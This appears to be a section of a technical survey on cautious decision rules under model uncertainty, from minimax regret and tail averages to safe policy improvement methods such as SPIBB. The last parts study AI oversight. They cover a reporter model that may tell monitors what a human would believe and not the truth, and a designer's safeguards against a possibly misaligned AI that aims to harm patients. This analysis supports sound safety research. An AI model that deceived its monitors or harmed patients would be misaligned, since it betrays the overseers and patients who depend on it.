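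A percentile rule scores an option by the highest return it reaches with at least a required probability, here 95 per cent. Acting has a 99 per cent chance of returning 1, so it scores 1. The rule gives no protection against disasters rarer than the permitted failure rate, here 5 per cent, so the agent would still act if acting returned minus a million under model B. With a return of −100 under model B, the agent is already less cautious than one that maximises expected value.

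The tail average, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average result over the worst 5 per cent of the probability. If the agent acts, this tail contains the 1 per cent on model B and 4 of the 99 per cent on model A, so the score is (0.01 × 0 + 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 = 0.8. The agent would wait if the tail were narrower than 1.25 per cent. Unlike the percentile, this score falls as the result under model B gets worse. If that result is −100, the score is −19.2. But good results within the tail can offset bad ones, and the score is only correct if the probabilities are. If model B should have had a probability of 5 per cent instead of 1, the correct score for acting would be 0.

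A Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of an option's best and worst payoffs. The agent acts if the weight on the worst payoff is below 0.8, or below about 0.008 if the payoff under model B is −100. The rule gives up the worst-case guarantee for a possible gain and doesn't take into account how likely either payoff is.

### Minimax regret over many steps

A minimax-regret agent can get out of the learning trap. At γ = 0.9, the best possible total is 10 under model A and 2 under model B, which gives these figures for the three policies compared earlier:

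| Policy | Largest regret if failure costs one step | Largest regret if failure is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Wait forever | 8 | 8 |
| Act once, then do whatever works better | 0.2 | 2 |
| Wait one step while checking which model is true | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The agent acts at once if failure wastes one step and checks first if failure is permanent. If it couldn't check and failure also did lasting harm L, it would refuse to act once L passed 6, while an agent that maximises expected value would refuse only once L passed 790.

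An odd weakness of the rule is that adding an option can change the agent's choice even if the agent doesn't choose the new option. Suppose a third option pays 0 under model A and 1 under model B. The best payoff under model B is now 1, so the largest regret is 1 for acting, 0.8 for waiting and 1 for the new option. An agent that has to pick a single option now waits instead of acting, although the payoffs of acting and waiting haven't changed.

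Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, show how to calculate regret step by step in tasks where the agent tries to reach a goal at low cost:

regret from a state = extra cost of the action + expected regret from the next state

The extra cost of an action is the total cost of taking it and acting optimally afterwards, minus the total cost of acting optimally from the start. An earlier approximation compared only the immediate costs of actions, so it could overlook high costs that followed a low-cost first action.

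If the uncertainty set is rectangular, applying this equation repeatedly finds the best policy exactly. If it isn't, the adversary can again combine errors that no single model contains. Rigter and colleagues limit this by making the adversary keep the same model for n steps. In the boat example, n = 2 would keep the current the same for both crossings. A larger n brings the calculation closer to the true regret, but the computing time can grow exponentially with the number of situations the agent can reach in n steps.

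The method was tested on three simulated problems. In one, a doctor chose daily treatments for a patient whose response was unknown. In another, a rescuer crossed a grid without knowing where the swamps and obstacles were. The third used real forecasts of currents in the Norwegian Sea to steer an underwater glider that might set off at any hour between 6 am and 6 pm. The method generally had a lower maximum regret than the alternatives, including a maximin policy. An exact method also did well on the rescue and glider problems, but it found no solution to the medical problems within ten minutes. On new models that the planner hadn't seen, the advantage held for the medical and rescue problems but was less clear for the glider.

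Rigter and colleagues scored every method by maximum regret, which their method minimises and maximin doesn't. The tests therefore show that the calculation works, but they don't measure how much worst-case performance the agent gave up by minimising regret.

### Percentiles and tail averages over many steps

Delage and Mannor applied the percentile criterion to MDPs in 2010. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) adapts it to start from an existing policy, the baseline. The agent picks the policy with the highest average return over its posterior, among those with at least a 1 − δ probability of doing at most a small margin worse than the baseline.

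The percentile rule is too hard to compute directly, so researchers often solve a robust MDP over a confidence region instead. That substitution brings back the excess protection that the rule was meant to avoid.

A tail average is another cautious substitute, because the average of the worst 5 per cent of results can't be higher than the best of them. Chen and Bowling's k-of-N rule (2012) approximates it by sampling. For each policy, the rule draws N models from the posterior and averages the policy's returns under the k models where it does worst. Setting k = N gives the ordinary average, and k = 1 with a large N comes close to maximin. In the act-or-wait problem with k = 1 and N = 20, acting scores 0 if any of the 20 draws is model B and 1 otherwise, which averages 0.82. With k = 1, the agent starts to wait only when N reaches 161.

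Soft-robust methods make a similar compromise. Some average a policy's return over all the models in the set, weighted by probability, and others mix that average with a tail average. With equal weight on the two averages, acting scores about 0.9. An agent that uses only the plain average maximises expected value, so it has no extra protection against a wrong model.

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) extends k-of-N to tasks with no fixed end and tests whether it can teach an agent caution. In each round of training, the agent draws N possible reward functions, finds the k under which its current policy does worst, and adjusts the policy to do better under those. The reward functions come from an ensemble of neural networks, which tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

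In the first test, the agent saw handwritten digits and received a reward of 1 for naming a digit correctly and 0 for a mistake. It could also ask for help, which always gave a reward of 0.25. The researchers then showed it pictures of clothing and letters, without telling it that asking for help was the safe choice. The table shows how often the 1-of-20 agent asked for help.

| Pictures | Adversary picks the worst network for the whole collection | Adversary picks the worst network for each picture |
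|---|---|---|
| Digits | Almost never | 2% |
| Letters | 6% | 68% |
| Clothing | 29% | 89% |

An agent that relied on a single network asked for help with less than 2 per cent of the clothing pictures. The 1-of-20 agent asked far more often when the adversary could choose separately for each picture, as a rectangular adversary can. Giving the adversary this extra power helped here because no digit is a correct label for a picture of clothing. It also reduced the reward only slightly on familiar digits. Asking for help loses at most 0.75, so asking 2 per cent of the time lowers the average reward by no more than 0.015. The letters the agent didn't ask about mostly looked like digits, such as "o" and "s".

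The agent still needed enough data to recognise a safe option. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1 per cent of the digits, a more pessimistic rule didn't make the agent ask for help more often, because the networks hadn't learned that asking was always rewarded. In another version of the experiment, help was sometimes unavailable, and asking for it then gave the worst reward. The pessimistic agents asked often when help was available and never when it wasn't.

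In the last test, the agent drove a simulated car. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches. When they later appeared on the road, the more pessimistic agents drove more slowly and hit fewer of them, while the others almost always drove at full speed. Mohammedalamen and colleagues set no reward for these new situations and judged the behaviour by eye, so the test can't show whether the lost speed was worth it. Their method also assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the state and is unsure only about rewards. They call this a strong assumption, and it would not hold for a driver on snow, who is also unsure how the car will respond.

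### Improving on a known baseline

Some rules don't try to guarantee a particular return. They guarantee that the agent does at least as well as the policy already in use. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, choose the policy that maximises

min over P in U of [return of the new policy under P − return of the baseline under P]

The baseline itself always scores 0, so if the true model is in the set, the agent never does worse than before.

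The rule is less conservative than the standard test because it compares the two policies under the same model. The standard test accepts a new policy only if its worst-case return is at least the baseline's best-case return. Suppose the baseline earns 5 under one model and 8 under another, and a new policy earns 6 and 9. The standard test compares 6 with 8 and rejects the new policy, even though it earns 1 more under either model. The baseline would fail this test against itself, since 5 is less than 8.

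The rule also lets the agent switch to a better action in states where it has good data and keep its baseline behaviour elsewhere, so it doesn't stop working just because some of its data are thin. In the act-or-wait problem, an agent whose baseline is to act continues to act, because waiting could lose 0.8, and an agent whose baseline is to wait continues to wait, because acting could lose 0.2.

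If the baseline's return is the same under every model, subtracting it makes no difference and the rule is maximin. The rule is less conservative only when model uncertainty affects the returns of both policies. Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so Petrik and colleagues propose an approximation that treats the effects of the baseline's actions as known exactly. They report that it did significantly better than standard methods when the model was uncertain. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline has some chance of taking every action, the approximation treats the whole model as exact and removes the protection.

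Laroche and colleagues' own method, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), is much simpler. The designer picks a minimum number of observations. In each state, the agent copies the baseline's probability for any action observed fewer times than that, and gives all the remaining probability to whichever other action has the highest estimated value. A relaxed version lets the agent take a rarely seen action less often than the baseline does, but not more often. The table shows both versions for one state with a minimum of 10.

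| Action | Observations | Estimated value | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60 | 0.6 | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Neither version takes action 3 more often than before, even though action 3 looks best, so the agent avoids the slot-machine problem. Both versions still take action 3, whereas an agent with a large uncertainty penalty would abandon it.

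Laroche and colleagues tested the methods on a small grid and on random MDPs, with 100,000 repetitions. They measured performance by the mean return and safety by the average return over the worst 1 per cent of runs. They report that SPIBB beat the existing methods on both measures in the random MDPs. The relaxed version of SPIBB has no safety guarantee, yet it was safer than the original and had a higher mean return in most cases. The robust method they compared it with must pass a safety test before its policy is used. It failed every time, so a designer who followed the procedure would have kept the baseline policy, with no improvement.

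The evidence that SPIBB is safe with little data comes from experiments rather than from its proof, because the proven guarantee is weak at the settings people use. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) sets the minimum at 10 observations because this gave the best compromise in its experiments. With that minimum, 20 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and 95 per cent confidence, Laroche and colleagues' formula allows a shortfall of about 170 times the largest possible return, before it subtracts any estimated improvement. Reducing the shortfall to a tenth of the largest possible return would require raising the minimum to about 28 million observations.

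### When the baseline is poor

Neither method guarantees an absolute level of return. If the old policy harms 30 per cent of patients, a new policy that also harms 30 per cent passes. Petrik and colleagues prove that their policy's loss, compared with the best policy, is never greater than the baseline's, but this still allows a large loss when the baseline's loss is large.

SPIBB can also preserve a mistake. If action 4 in the table is dangerous, the original version keeps taking it 10 per cent of the time, however low its estimated value, until the data contain enough examples of it. The relaxed version drops the action after two bad results. This may explain why the relaxed version was safer in the tests, but two unlucky results could also make it drop a good action.

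A baseline that always takes the same action in each state causes the opposite problem. The other actions have no observations and a baseline probability of zero, so SPIBB copies the zeros and never changes the policy. If the baseline sometimes tries other actions, the agent can slowly escape the learning trap. In the two-armed example, the old policy chose arm 2 in 4 of 10,004 pulls. SPIBB would keep choosing it at that rate, and if the designer retrained the agent on the new data, arm 2 would reach 10 observations after about 15,000 more pulls.

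### Pessimism about selected questions

A designer can also keep the worst-case rule but apply it only to certain questions, as Cohen proposes in *Safety cases for Pessimism*. Suppose an assistant can send a client a message, which is worth 1 unless it is false or annoys the client, in which case it is worth 0. Saying nothing is worth 0.2. The assistant thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the message will annoy the client. A fully pessimistic assistant that counts annoyance as plausible says nothing. An assistant that is pessimistic only about lying averages over the client's mood, so a true message has an expected value of 0.95. It sends the message unless the message is false under at least one plausible model.

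The agent needs data to know what the question means. For lying, Cohen suggests a dataset of truths and lies in which every lie earned the lowest reward. Some models that fit this data will predict the lowest reward only for lies that people can recognise, while others will predict it for all lies. A pessimistic agent acts on the predictions of the second kind, so it avoids even lies that nobody would catch.

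Cohen applies the same idea to a puzzle by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in which an AI system guards a diamond and a second program, the reporter, reports whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on labelled videos. A reporter could fit the labels by reporting whether the diamond is actually there, or by reporting what a person watching the video would believe, in which case a clever thief could fool it. Cohen would train many reporters and raise the alarm if any of them reports that the diamond is gone. This works as long as at least one of them reports accurately.

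Cohen doesn't say who should select the questions, but in practice the designer has to, because someone must collect and label the examples. The agent then has no special protection against a danger the designer leaves off the list. Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers simple events that nobody thought of in advance, and selective pessimism gives up that protection in exchange for an agent that can act. The designer can also make the list too long, since each added question gives the agent another reason to refuse. A list that covered everything would bring back full pessimism.

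### The frontier between the best and worst case

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) use the Hurwicz rule to study a designer who doesn't know whether an AI system shares their goals. The AI decides which patients get a treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it harms, and not treating is worth 0. The designer knows what share of each group of patients would benefit, but not which patients. In the best case, the AI is aligned and its data identify as well as possible which patients would benefit. In the worst case, the AI aims to do harm and its data help it do so.

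The designer's two safeguards are to fix the share of each group that the AI may treat and to limit how much the AI can learn from its data about who would benefit. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, four in nine patients in a group would benefit, and the designer puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case.

| Design | Best case | Worst case | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
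| Unlimited data, treat 4 in 9 | 0.44 | −0.44 | −0.11 |
| Limited data, treat 1 in 6 | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.03 |

The main result concerns the frontier, the set of designs for which no other design does better in one case without doing worse in the other. With unlimited data, the frontier is a straight line with a slope of −1, so every gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case. Treating fewer patients reduces the gain and the loss by the same amount. Limiting the data improves the trade-off. In the last row of the table, the designer gains three units in the best case for each unit lost in the worst.

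The limit works because it restricts a misaligned AI more than an aligned one. It allows data that identify patients who are certain to benefit, but not data that could identify patients with less than a one in three chance of benefiting. An aligned AI can therefore fill its quota with patients the treatment will help. A misaligned AI can't find a group in which fewer than a third would benefit, so some of its patients recover anyway. When most patients would benefit, the best limit is the reverse, because the AI's job is then to find the few who should go without treatment.

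Fudenberg and Liang also prove that the designer should delegate to the AI first in groups where the treatment helps about half the patients. In their example, the treatment benefits 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10 of patients in three age groups. Calculations from their formulas show that the designer stops using the AI for the 1/10 group once the weight on the worst case reaches 0.56, for the 7/10 group at 0.71 and for the 4/9 group at 0.9. A maximin designer, whose weight is 1, doesn't use it for any group.

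A designer who delegates gives up the guarantee of doing no worse than they could without the AI. The weight on the worst case expresses an attitude, not a probability, so evidence that an AI is probably aligned doesn't change the answer unless the designer changes the weight. The model allows only a perfectly aligned AI or one that does as much harm as it can, and the designer makes a single decision. Fudenberg and Liang suggest studying partly aligned systems and repeated decisions next. Repeated decisions would let the designer learn from the AI's early results, at the risk of some early harm. To limit the data, the designer must also know how much it could reveal, which is difficult with medical images or free-text notes, where an AI may find patterns that people can't.
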